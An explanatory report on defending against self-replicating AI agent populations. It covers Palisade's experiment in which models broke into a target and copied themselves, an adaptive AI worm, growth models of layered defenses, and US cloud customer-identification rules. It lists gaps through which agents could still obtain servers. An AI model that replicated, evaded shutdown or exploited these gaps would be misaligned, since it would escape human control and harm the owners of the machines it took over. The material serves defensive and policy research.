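# Ecosystem-level defenses against feral AI agent populations

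## What a feral AI agent population is and what it needs to survive

A feral AI agent population is a set of AI agents that keep themselves running and copy themselves without any person or organization controlling them. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program that underlies a chatbot) that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act on computers and services over many steps. The owner of a misbehaving program can usually switch it off, but a feral population has no owner. Defenders can still reach what these agents depend on, including rented computers, payment services, network access and badly secured devices. Ecosystem-level defenses target these resources rather than any single model.

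By the end of October 2026, nobody had confirmed that such a population existed. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that month that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists today, although its own experiment suggested that small models may be only months away from becoming one. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, also describes self-replicating models as a future development. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, would have picked the summer of 2027 as the time to be really worried. The lack of a confirmed case is limited evidence that no such population exists, because an agent that pays for a small server and does no visible harm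 looks much like any other web application.

### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a model needs a harness to count as an agent. The harness is software that turns the model's output into actions, such as a command on a server or a request to a website, and passes the results back to the model as new input. The agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and starts again, so it can try a second approach when the first one fails.

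The model is a file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the file can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access over the internet, so they can cut off a customer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as those in Alibaba's Qwen family, and no provider can withdraw them afterward. Safety training does not help much either, because anyone with the weights can remove it by further training.

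Inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, takes up memory and processors for as long as an agent is active. This gives the agent a running cost that ordinary malware has almost none of. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a mid-sized Qwen model needs two high-end graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that usually carry out inference), which rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Two smaller Qwen models each run on a single older GPU at $1 to $2 an hour. At the smaller models' prices, an agent that rents its hardware needs $24 to $48 a day to keep running, and more to start a copy of itself.

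### Domestication and ferality

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, take the word "feral" from biology. The usual test of whether an animal is domesticated is who controls its reproduction. Dog breeders, for example, decide which dogs mate and therefore which genes are passed on. Domesticated animals go feral when they escape and breed without human control again. House cats are at best incompletely domesticated, because most choose their own mates. By this test, AI systems have so far been thoroughly domesticated, because people, rather than competition among models in the wild, determine which models are developed, released and retired. AI systems would go feral if they started to copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do.

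Losing control over copying matters because it can lead to natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the difference. Suppose that copies of an agent differ slightly in their instructions, and that one version happens to attract less attention from the companies that host it. That version lasts longer and makes more copies, which carry the same instructions. After some generations it becomes the most common version, even if nobody intended this.

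However, dog breeding also meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, and it has produced many animals that are meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich therefore focus on who does the selecting. Human breeders kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. Blind selection, where no one chooses, favors whatever survives and spreads, which in nature has usually meant self-preservation and competition for resources. Domesticated AI systems in this sense can still be dangerous, as they would be if an army bred them to be lethal. Selection also requires variation, so a feral population of identical copies would not evolve, and Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses lack any source of variation. They also allow that sufficiently capable agents might plan changes to their own successors, in which case the selection would no longer be blind.

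Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, three researchers in biology and AI, find the comparison with livestock too comforting. Their main objection is that farmers select for superficial traits such as the taste of milk, while AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which is what keeps humans in control. They add that open-weight models are easy to copy and many people influence which ones spread, so the process looks less like husbandry and more like ecology. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many people is still breeding, as it was with medieval crops, and that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. His first reply seems sound as long as a person decides whether to make each copy. The second is less convincing because a chess program cannot rent a server to run on.

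Both sides agree that any imperfect attempt to eradicate a population already at large removes the copies that are easiest to remove and leaves the others to multiply, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks that some release into the wild is bound to happen eventually, by accident or malice, and that the agents would then be very hard to stamp out completely. He nevertheless expects a long contest like the one between malware and antivirus software, without a final victory for either side. How strongly a defense favors resistant copies depends on how much the copies differ in ways that matter to that defense. A filter that recognizes one style of behavior would favor copies that behave differently, while a clean-up that misses some machines at random would not favor any particular kind of copy.

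### Three forms and what each needs

A weight-based replicator copies the model's weights to new machines and runs them there. The finished copy doesn't depend on any AI company, so nobody can cut it off by closing an account. The disadvantage of this method is the size of the weights. The largest model that Air and colleagues copied has about 119 gigabytes of weights, and the receiving machine needs enough disk space to store them and enough processor memory to run them. Anyone monitoring the network or the machine can also see large transfers and busy graphics processors, although companies that work with AI produce the same signs every day.

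A personality self-replicator copies only its instructions and memory files, and rents or steals access to a model that someone else runs. For an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that spread quickly in early 2026, these files total about 50 kilobytes, less than a two-millionth of the 119 gigabytes above. The copy can start within moments on a cheap server. It can also vary easily, because such agents rewrite their own memory files in ordinary use, whereas a file of weights is normally copied unchanged. Its weakness is that it must call a model provider for every step it takes. This makes the provider a chokepoint, a service that many agents must use and few organizations control. Agents can get around a particular provider by switching to another, or to a company that hosts an open-weight model and checks its customers less closely.

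A self-funding agent earns money, honestly or by fraud, and spends it on servers and inference. Agents of the other two kinds may also support themselves this way, but this form needs separate treatment because the defenses differ. A self-funding agent does not need to break into anything, so repairing vulnerable machines does not stop it. It does need a way to receive and send money, and accounts with the providers that sell it computing power. Two kinds of check apply here. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a provider to verify a customer's identity before serving them, and proposals known as know-your-agent (KYA) would tie an AI agent to an identity, a responsible person and revocable permissions.

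| Need | Weight-based replicator | Personality self-replicator | Agent that pays its own way | Defense that could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Its own copy of the weights | Access to a model that someone else runs | Either | Model providers can close accounts; no one can withdraw open weights |
| Computing power | Disk space, memory and processors for the whole model | A small server | Rented servers, and rented GPUs if it runs its own model | Customer checks at cloud providers |
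| Money | Little if it takes over machines, otherwise rent | Fees for hosting and inference, unless it steals access or finds free offers | Income that exceeds its costs | KYC in the payment system |
| Access and identity | Credentials for each new machine, or a rental account | Accounts or stolen keys at a host and a model provider | Accounts with hosts, model providers and payment services | KYC and KYA; detection of rogue traffic |
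| Vulnerable machines | Essential if it does not rent | Useful, as a place to run or a source of stolen keys | Not needed | Repair and clean-up of devices; counter-worms (self-spreading software that removes or blocks other self-spreading software) |

No single defense in the table stops all three forms. Customer checks at cloud providers, for instance, do nothing about a replicator that runs only on machines it has broken into, and they may push other replicators toward breaking into machines.

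### METR's threat model and the question of shutdown

Concern about these populations became specific in 2024, when METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, published its rogue replication threat model. Air and colleagues credit METR with defining autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. In 2026, Reid and colleagues also called the danger rogue replication and described how it would unfold. One or a few agents would gain the ability to copy themselves, secure computing power for the copies, and evade attempts to stop them. The resulting population would sustain itself, outlive the task for which someone deployed the original, and keep acting without anyone's authorization.

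Reid and colleagues are pessimistic about shutdown. Someone inside an organization can order all of its agents to stop, but no central party has the standing to do that on the open internet, and no one can enforce a shutdown across a whole population once it is loose. An organization that deploys agents can set limits in advance on the number of copies, the resources they use and their total spending, or it can choose a model too weak to replicate. These precautions are sensible, but only a careful deployer takes them, and someone who releases a replicating agent on purpose will set no limits.

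AI developers now give this ability less prominence in their safety policies than they once did, so their pre-release testing may not cover the gap. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. Version 2.0, in 2024, reduced it to a checkpoint, and version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from those thresholds, as Air and colleagues recount. OpenAI moved it from a tracked category to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. Developers' thresholds also never bound the people who download open-weight models.

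### Palisade's replication experiment

A May 2026 paper by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a security research lab, is the most direct test so far of whether current models could replicate if they tried. The agent had to break into a second machine before copying itself there, whereas earlier experiments gave agents access from the start.

Most runs took place on a single server with two isolated compartments, one for the agent and one for the target. The target ran a web application with one deliberate security flaw. Palisade gave the agent a single prompt to exploit the target, extract login credentials and copy a working model and its harness there. The agent had to find the flaw and choose how to copy the model without human help. Palisade counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests. The Qwen models copied their own weights, while the Claude and GPT models, which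 cannot access theirs, installed a Qwen model instead.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
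| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The headline figure is the rise from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6 within a year. Palisade's percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, which is reasonable for a measure of ability but makes a large difference for GPT-5.4 and the larger Qwen model. The samples are also small, and with 36 runs, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is about 65% to 90%. Even so, the increase from Opus 4 is far too large to be due to chance.

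Almost all of the gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 came after the break-in, in the tedious work of moving a huge file and starting inference. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but transferred the weights in only 8 and had a working copy in 2. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs and transferred the weights in all 35. These results provide very little evidence about whether models have become better at breaking into defended machines, because the break-in was already easy for the oldest Claude model in the test.

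Palisade also tested whether a copy could make another copy. In the compartment set-up, the larger Qwen model's copies succeeded against a second target in 9% of runs and against a third in 6%, again without refusals. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B then completed a chain across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw at each of the three targets. The chain started from one prompt and took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. Each copy received the same weights and prompt as its parent, so there was no inherited variation for selection to act on.

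Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were weak. The targets had no web application firewall, intrusion detection or limit on repeated attempts, and each stored its login credentials where real applications rarely keep them. Each also had a suitable GPU, which only a small fraction of servers on the internet have. The agents already had the name of the machine to attack. Outside the experiment, they would have to find one that is reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough. Air and colleagues consider this search the most likely bottleneck, but they did not test it.

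The other limitation is that the prompt told every agent to replicate, so the experiment tests whether models can replicate but not whether they would do so unprompted. The UK's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as the measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But Air and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which over half the models tested tried to replicate when operational pressure gave them a reason to. Whether models replicate unprompted may matter less for defense than it seems, because a criminal can tell an agent to replicate and then lose control of it. Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals with AI agents than about AI acting on its own.

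Palisade also published a simulator that extrapolates from these measurements. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the simulator projects 13,000 copies within twelve hours for Opus. That is a doubling roughly every 53 minutes, which fits the 30 to 60 minutes that one replication took in the experiment. The simulator chains copies together at the measured speeds and success rates and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. Palisade calls the result an upper limit, since real agents would have to search for machines and hardened defenses would stop most attempts. The projection also calls for caution because each copy would have to be as capable as Opus to keep spreading at Opus's success rate, and the copies that Opus made in the experiment were Qwen models.

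## The 2003 internet quarantine study: how fast and how complete a defense must be

A defense against a spreading population can fail because it starts too late or leaves too many routes open. Research on computer worms, programs that copy themselves between machines on a network without human help, provides useful estimates of both limits. In July 2001, a worm called Code Red infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Two years later, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a similar worm in *Internet Quarantine* to find out what it would take to contain it.

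"Internet Quarantine" studied containment, which means blocking traffic between infected and healthy machines, because repair was far too slow. Most machines with the flaw that the Code Red worm used went sixteen days without a repair, and thousands still had it after six weeks.

### The simulated worm

The simulation had 360,000 vulnerable machines among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second and immediately infected any vulnerable machine it reached. The infected share of the vulnerable machines, i, grows according to di/dt = βi(1 − i), where β is the rate at which one infected machine reaches vulnerable ones. Growth is exponential at first and slows once the worm has infected most of the vulnerable machines.

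A worm gets a head start if it happens to find a few vulnerable machines in its first minutes. Because of this chance variation, Moore and colleagues ran each scenario at least 100 times and judged a defense by the 95th percentile of infection, the level that only one run in twenty exceeded. They called a defense completely effective if it held the worm to 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

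The study compared two methods, at first assuming that every machine on the internet took part in the defense. Address blocking means keeping a list of infected machines and dropping everything they send. Content filtering means finding a signature, a pattern of bytes that identifies the worm, and dropping any message that contains it.

| Addresses tried per second | Infection limit after 24 hours | Time allowed when blocking addresses | Time allowed when filtering content |
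|---|---|---|---|
| 10, like Code Red | 1% | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 10% | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10% | Not given | 2 minutes |

Filtering allows more time because one signature stops every copy of the worm, so the only delay that matters is from the first infection until the filter starts. Address blocking needs a new list entry for each infected machine, so every infection brings its own delay. Only one address in about 11,900 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine that tried ten addresses a second needed about 20 minutes to find a victim. If defenders block each machine sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average and the worm dies out. If they take longer, the worm eventually reaches every vulnerable machine.

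Defenses against AI agents differ in the same way. A cloud company that closes rogue accounts one by one is doing something like address blocking, so its success depends on how long each account lasts. A rule that recognizes all the agents at once works more like a content filter.

### Incomplete coverage and faster worms

Full participation is unrealistic, so Moore and colleagues repeated the simulation with only some networks filtering content, using a map of the 2001 internet and a reaction time of two hours. Even when 75% of customer networks filtered content at their own borders, the worm reached more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filtering by the largest internet service providers (ISPs), which carry traffic between other networks, worked much better. When the 20 largest filtered content, the worm reached only a minority of machines, and when the 40 largest did, it reached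 less than 5%.

Once a worm spreads fast enough, a quicker reaction cannot make up for incomplete coverage. The 100 largest ISPs cover about 99% of the paths between vulnerable machines. Even if they reacted in less than a second, a worm making 100 infection attempts a second still infected at least 18% of the machines, because it kept spreading along the uncovered paths.

The Slammer worm, which appeared on January 25, 2003, soon confirmed how little time there might be to respond. It used a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which a patch had been available for six months. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Code Red had doubled about every 37 minutes. Slammer was especially easy to filter because it used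 a network port that little else needed, and many sites blocked that port within an hour. By then the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine, so the filters relieved congestion without limiting the spread.

CAIDA's *Fundamental Limits*, a talk outline from the internet measurement center where Moore and Shannon worked, raises the slightly more hopeful possibility that participating ISPs could save themselves even if the rest of the internet fails, which would give them a reason to join before others do. Defenders could also install a filter before any worm appears, and they would have had six months to do so for the flaw that Slammer exploited.

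### What has changed since 2003

The advantage of content filtering depends on every copy of the worm looking alike. Moore and colleagues noted that a worm regularly changing its form could, at the extreme, require a separate signature for each infected machine, and filtering would then work no better than blocking addresses. AI agents make this case more likely. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an open-weight model that runs on a single GPU. The worm inspects each machine and devises an attack for it, instead of carrying a fixed set.

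Guan and colleagues ran the worm in 15 seven-day trials on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. It copied itself to 20.4 machines on average, or 62% of the network. By reading published security notices, it also exploited three flaws made public after the model's training ended. Patching a fixed set of flaws was enough to interrupt earlier worms, but each patch closes only one of this worm's many routes. The worm also had no central server to shut down, because infected machines with GPUs ran the model for those without.

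The worm had no features for hiding itself, so the trials provide little evidence about how hard it would be to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation. It adds that dividing networks into segments, isolating infected machines, revoking stolen credentials and patching still block the worm's routes.

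AI replicators that copy their own weights spread more slowly than Slammer did, so defenders may have hours or days to respond instead of minutes. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fit into a single network packet, whereas these replicators have to transfer gigabytes and run a model at every step. Guan and colleagues' worm needed a week to reach about 20 machines, and one replication in Palisade's experiment took 30 to 60 minutes with the target already chosen. However, defenders would need to recognize behavior rather than a fixed pattern of bytes, and encryption now prevents carriers from reading most of the traffic they pass on.

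The finding about coverage probably carries over best to AI agents. Filtering by 100 large ISPs worked better than filtering by more than 5,000 customer networks, because so much traffic had to pass through those ISPs. Large cloud companies, model providers and payment services may hold a similar position, though only for agents that rent what they need.

### Growth, removal and the reproduction number

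Suppose each copy of an agent creates new copies at an average rate of b per day, and copies disappear at a rate of d per day because someone removes them or their resources run out. The population then grows at the rate b − d and doubles every ln 2/(b − d) days. An average copy lasts 1/d days, so it creates b/d new copies. This ratio is the reproduction number, R. The population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

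In an invented example, b is 0.30 a day and d is 0.05 a day. Each copy lasts 20 days on average and founds six others, so R is 6. Net growth is 0.25 a day, so the population doubles every 2.8 days. If nobody notices for 28 days, it grows by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100, and ten copies become 11,000. The population grows tenfold in about nine days, so defenders who tolerate ten times as many copies gain only nine more days. These rates illustrate the calculation, and a real forecast would need detection delays from actual breaches and removal rates from past clean-ups.

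Defenders could make the population shrink by blocking attempts to copy. Blocking a share q lowers R to 6(1 − q), which is below 1 only if q exceeds 83%. Alternatively, without blocking any attempts, they could remove copies more than six times as fast, so that the average copy lasts less than 3.3 days.

Blocking less than the threshold slows the population without stopping it. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) shows this for agents that must request permission to start more agents. If each agent makes ten requests, approving more than one in ten gives the population a chance to grow without limit. If an average of three requests per agent succeed, populations that escape take a median of 11 generations to reach 100,000 agents. A cap on the total number of agents contains such a population, but nobody can enforce one on the open internet.

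Both rates may also change as the population grows. Air and colleagues expect each generation of models to make self-replication possible on cheaper hardware, which would give a replicator more machines to use and raise b. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) argues that collaboration among agents creates a population threshold for takeoff. If so, growth per copy depends on the number of copies, and defenders who act early might only have to push the population below the threshold.

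### Layered defenses and correlated failure

A single defense that blocks 83% of attempts may be hard to build, but weaker ones can be combined. Suppose, for example, that a customer check at a cloud company and another at a payment service each block 60% of attempts. If they fail independently, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of attempts get past both, and R falls from 6 to 0.96.

Now suppose that 10% of attempts escape both layers for the same reason, perhaps because both companies check identity documents with the same service, which accepts some forgeries. Each layer still blocks 60% of all attempts, so it blocks two-thirds of the remaining 90%. If the layers block those attempts independently, the share of all attempts that gets through is 10% + 90% × 1/3 × 1/3 = 20%. R is then 1.2, and the population grows.

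| Defense in the invented example | Attempts that get through | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6 | Doubles in 2.8 days |
| One layer that blocks 60% | 40% | 2.4 | Doubles in 10 days |
| Two independent layers | 16% | 0.96 | Halves in 347 days |
| Two layers with a shared 10% gap | 20% | 1.2 | Doubles in 69 days |
| Shared gap, but copies removed twice as fast | 20% | 0.6 | Halves in 17 days |

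Defenders who test each layer separately cannot tell the two-layer cases apart, because each layer blocks 60% of attempts in both. They would have to run the same attempts against both layers and count how many get past both. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which models how rogue behavior spreads among agents, treats independence only as a baseline, since shared prompts and common model versions can make failures cluster. Failures in defenses can also cluster if several providers use the same detection model or list of suspicious accounts.

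The table also shows that an R just below 1 gives little protection. The population takes almost a year to halve, and it never disappears if new copies keep arriving. With two independent layers and one new release a day, the population in the example settles at about 500 copies. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) examines such a case, in which a source stays active although its descendants cannot sustain themselves. Faster removal helps with both problems, and in the example, removing copies twice as fast more than makes up for the shared gap.

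### Selection for copies that escape

All of this assumes that the copies are alike. If they differ, a partial defense favors the copies it misses, and a shrinking population can recover, as insect pests do when a few of them resist a pesticide.

Suppose 1,000 copies exist when a new filter starts blocking 90% of copying attempts, so that R falls to 0.6. One copy differs in a way the filter does not recognize, so its R is still 6. On average, the total falls to about 780 by day 16, returns to 1,000 by day 24 and then grows as fast as it did before the filter. From day 26 on, most copies descend from that one. For the first two weeks, anyone who counts only the total would conclude that the filter is working.

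Biologists call this evolutionary rescue. A sudden change, such as a drug, leaves a population unable to replace itself, and a rare variant that can still grow saves it from extinction. The population shrinks and then recovers along a U-shaped curve, which Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, describe as the sum of a falling curve for the original type and a rising curve for the variant. Alexander, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary rescue*, compared models from conservation and medicine and found that both predict rescue is more likely when the population is large, varied or quick to mutate, and when the change is mild. This is another reason to act early, because a longer delay leaves a larger and probably more varied population.

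The rescuing variant may already exist when the change comes, or it may arise while the population shrinks. Orr and Unckless find that an existing variant is the more likely source if its starting share exceeds u/r, where u is the rate at which new variants arise per generation and r is the rate at which the original type declines. A stronger defense makes the population decline faster, which leaves fewer individuals in which a new variant could appear. In the invented example, a population with R below 1 makes about R/(1 − R) further copies per original copy. At an R of 0.96, 1,000 copies make 24,000 more, and at 0.6 they make 1,500. If one new copy in 10,000 escapes the filter, the expected number of such copies is 2.4 in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

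Doctors have traditionally treated infections hard for similar reasons, but Alexander and colleagues describe how killing the sensitive strain frees the resistant one from competing with it for resources in the body. In some models, this effect is strong enough to make a moderate dose the best choice. The effect would apply to agents only if copies compete. Copies that need the same few vulnerable machines with GPUs might limit each other's spread, whereas copies that rent from large cloud companies would hardly affect each other.

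Combining defenses can make escape much less likely. In an untreated patient with HIV, every possible single-point mutation arises many times a day, and one mutation is often enough to resist one drug. A virus with the two separate mutations needed to survive two drugs is far rarer. Similarly, if one copy in 1,000 can get past each of two layers of defense and the two abilities are unrelated, only one in a million can get past both. But if one trick defeats both layers, the second adds no protection against copies that can use it. Correlated failure therefore lets more attempts through at the start and makes it easier for the population to adapt.

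### Where the biology may not apply to software

Some assumptions of the rescue models are probably too favorable to defenders. Orr and Unckless treat new variants as random mutations, but an agent that fails to open an account can work out why and try something else. Guan and colleagues' worm already revises its approach when an attack fails. Agents could also send each other a method that works, so a copy could acquire it without descending from the agent that discovered it. Bacteria similarly pass genes to unrelated neighbors, a process that Alexander and colleagues note rescue models have largely neglected.

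Defenders also can't rely on chance extinction as much as doctors can. In the biological model, a variant that rescues the population has only a small advantage, so most such variants die out before they become common. A single agent with an R of 6 has about a five-in-six chance of founding a lasting line, if every copy faces the same constant rates of copying and removal.

Extinction may not be final either, because someone can restart an agent from stored files years later, and anyone can download open weights again. *Evolutionary tracking is determined by differential selection on demographic rates* distinguishes evolutionary rescue from demographic rescue, in which newcomers from elsewhere make up the losses. Restarted agents and new downloads would be newcomers of this kind, so a defense that has driven the population down must stay in place to stop the next release.

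Other differences favor defenders. Orr and Unckless assume that conditions stay the same after the initial change, but defenders can study the copies that escaped and update the filter. Escaping the filter may also make an agent spread more slowly, as drug resistance often does to microbes. For example, an agent that avoids attention by copying itself once a month has a b of about 0.03 a day, which already puts its R below 1 in the invented example. Software can also copy itself exactly, which no living population does. If all copies stay identical, as in Palisade's chain, a filter that recognizes one has a good chance of recognizing the rest.

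## The US customer-identification rule for cloud providers: denying rented compute

To rent a server, an agent needs an account with a cloud provider, and most providers ask new customers for little more than an email address and a payment method. Since 2021, the US government has been working on a rule that would add an identity check. The rule is aimed at foreign hackers, but the check would also apply to a feral agent trying to rent servers. According to the Commerce Department, four large companies dominate the market, so checks at a few firms could cover much of the supply.

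### From an executive order to a proposed rule

Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, told the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order was aimed at hackers abroad who rented American servers for their attacks. They could switch servers before investigators caught up with them, and some rented through foreign resellers who might not know who their customers were. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the plan to AI. Under the planned rules, foreign resellers would also have to verify customers, and providers would have to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

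In January 2024, Commerce proposed a single rule to implement both orders, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It covers infrastructure as a service, meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software they choose. Anyone in the United States who offers such a service, including a reseller, would count as a provider. Providers would have to check customers' identities regardless of the size of the purchase, even for free trials.

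Each provider would have to write a customer identification program. Before opening an account, it would collect a foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and telephone number. It would also log the IP addresses the customer uses to access the account. If the customer is a company, the provider would need the same details about its beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who control it or own at least 25% of it. The provider would then check documents or other evidence until it had a "reasonable belief" about who these people were. If it could not, it might refuse, restrict, close or more closely monitor the account. It would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

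Each year, the provider would send Commerce a certification that includes the number of foreign accounts it could not verify and its plan for keeping people who failed the check from opening new ones. A willful violation could bring a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. Civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more.

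The secretary of commerce could also bar or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for a whole country, if they used American servers for cyberattacks. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply. That delay may be acceptable for sanctions against a known group of hackers, but it is far too slow for a population of agents that doubles within days or weeks.

A provider could get an exemption from the identity checks by running an approved program against abuse. It would look for warning signs such as suspicious documents, unusual account activity or complaints from victims, and restrict or close accounts in response. Commerce would also consider whether the provider helps the police and shares abuse data with other providers. Some commenters objected that exemptions would defeat the purpose of the order. But a good abuse program might work better than an identity check against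 feral agents, because an agent with convincing documents could still attract attention by what it does with the server.

### The rule's uncertain status

The proposal does not appear to have become law, although its status in late 2026 is uncertain. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as not yet enacted, but the entry is based on a copy from March 2025. More recent evidence concerns only the proposal's legal basis. In March 2026, the president continued the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, and the Federal Register (2026) notice lists Executive Order 13984 among the steps taken to address it. The notice also confirms that an order of January 20, 2025 revoked Executive Order 14110.

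The order behind the basic identity check is therefore still in force, but the order behind both the training reports and the duty on foreign resellers has been revoked. Executive Order 13984 does mention people who sublease cloud services, so Commerce might still be able to justify some checks on resold capacity.

US export rules for AI chips are separate and just as unsettled. They affect how many GPUs reach a country but do little to stop an agent from renting two of them for a day. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted exports of advanced chips, partly to limit China's access to computing power in other countries' data centers. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, though the law firm Pillsbury later noted that it was still legally in effect. Once the rule is gone, no US export control would appear to restrict cloud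 rental, according to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*. The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes a companion rule that introduced a know-your-customer form, but it concerns the supply chain for advanced chips. In March 2026, Commerce also withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

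### Large training runs and small rentals

The training reports would not have revealed a feral agent even if the order behind them had survived. An agent that runs an existing model does not train anything, so its provider would have nothing to report. It would also use far less compute than the reports were meant to cover. Commerce left the exact threshold for later, but Executive Order 14110 used an interim figure of 10²⁶ operations. A high-end GPU performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so the two GPUs that Air and colleagues' mid-sized Qwen model needs would take about 1,600 years to reach that figure.

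Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme built around such a threshold in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The US government and industry would set the threshold at an amount of computing power that captures the development of the most advanced models, and adjust it as the technology changes. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report the risky ones, while most other customers would notice nothing. They also argued that controls on rental are more precise than controls on chip sales, since a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

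The power to cut off access would also be valuable against feral agents, but the threshold would exclude almost all of them. Lowering it enough to cover an agent on two GPUs would also cover many students, researchers and small companies. Commerce's identity check fits this threat better because it has no threshold, so it would apply even to the cheap server that a personality self-replicator needs.

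### Where an agent could still rent

The proposal leaves open several other ways to obtain computing power, as the table shows. The table's answers for marketplaces and hosted models are interpretations of the proposal's definitions, since Commerce did not address feral agents.

| How an agent might get computing power | Identity check under the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|
| Rents from a US provider under a foreign identity | Yes, for any amount |
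| Rents from a US provider and claims to be a US customer | Lighter, since the provider only needs "reasonable due diligence" about the claim |
| Rents American capacity through a foreign reseller | Yes, but this duty came from the revoked order |
| Rents from a US provider's foreign subsidiary | No |
| Rents from a foreign company with its own servers abroad | No |
| Rents someone's GPU through an online marketplace | Unclear |
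| Pays for access to a model that someone else runs | Probably not, because the customer cannot install software |
| Takes over a legitimate customer's account | No check at the time, only periodic reviews of customer information |

The rule excludes US customers because Executive Order 13984 concerns foreign threats. This exclusion makes less sense for feral agents, which have no nationality. An agent would have good reason to claim to be American, and the check would then depend on how carefully the provider tested that claim. The rule excludes foreign subsidiaries because commenters argued that including them would go beyond the order.

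Online marketplaces let people rent out their GPUs. On a literal reading, the proposal would make an American who rents out a gaming computer a cloud provider, required to have a written identification program and submit a yearly certification to Commerce. Few people would comply, and Commerce would have trouble finding those who did not. Putting the duty on the marketplace would be more practical, but the definitions do not make clear whether a company that only matches owners with renters is a provider.

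The gap for hosted models matters most for personality self-replicators, because the proposal would probably cover only the servers they rent. A model provider could still check its customers voluntarily. It can also see what they ask the model to do, which a company that only rents out servers often cannot.

Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem here than it was for worms, because an agent that one provider rejects can apply to another. In a hypothetical example, two-thirds of providers check identities, and each check stops 95% of the agents that face it. If every new copy applies once, to a random provider, the checks block 63% of attempts and reduce an R of 6 to 2.2. If copies keep applying until a provider accepts them, nearly all of them eventually get a server, and the checks only delay them. Providers could limit repeated attempts by sharing information about rejected applicants,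 although an agent could still go to a provider outside the group.

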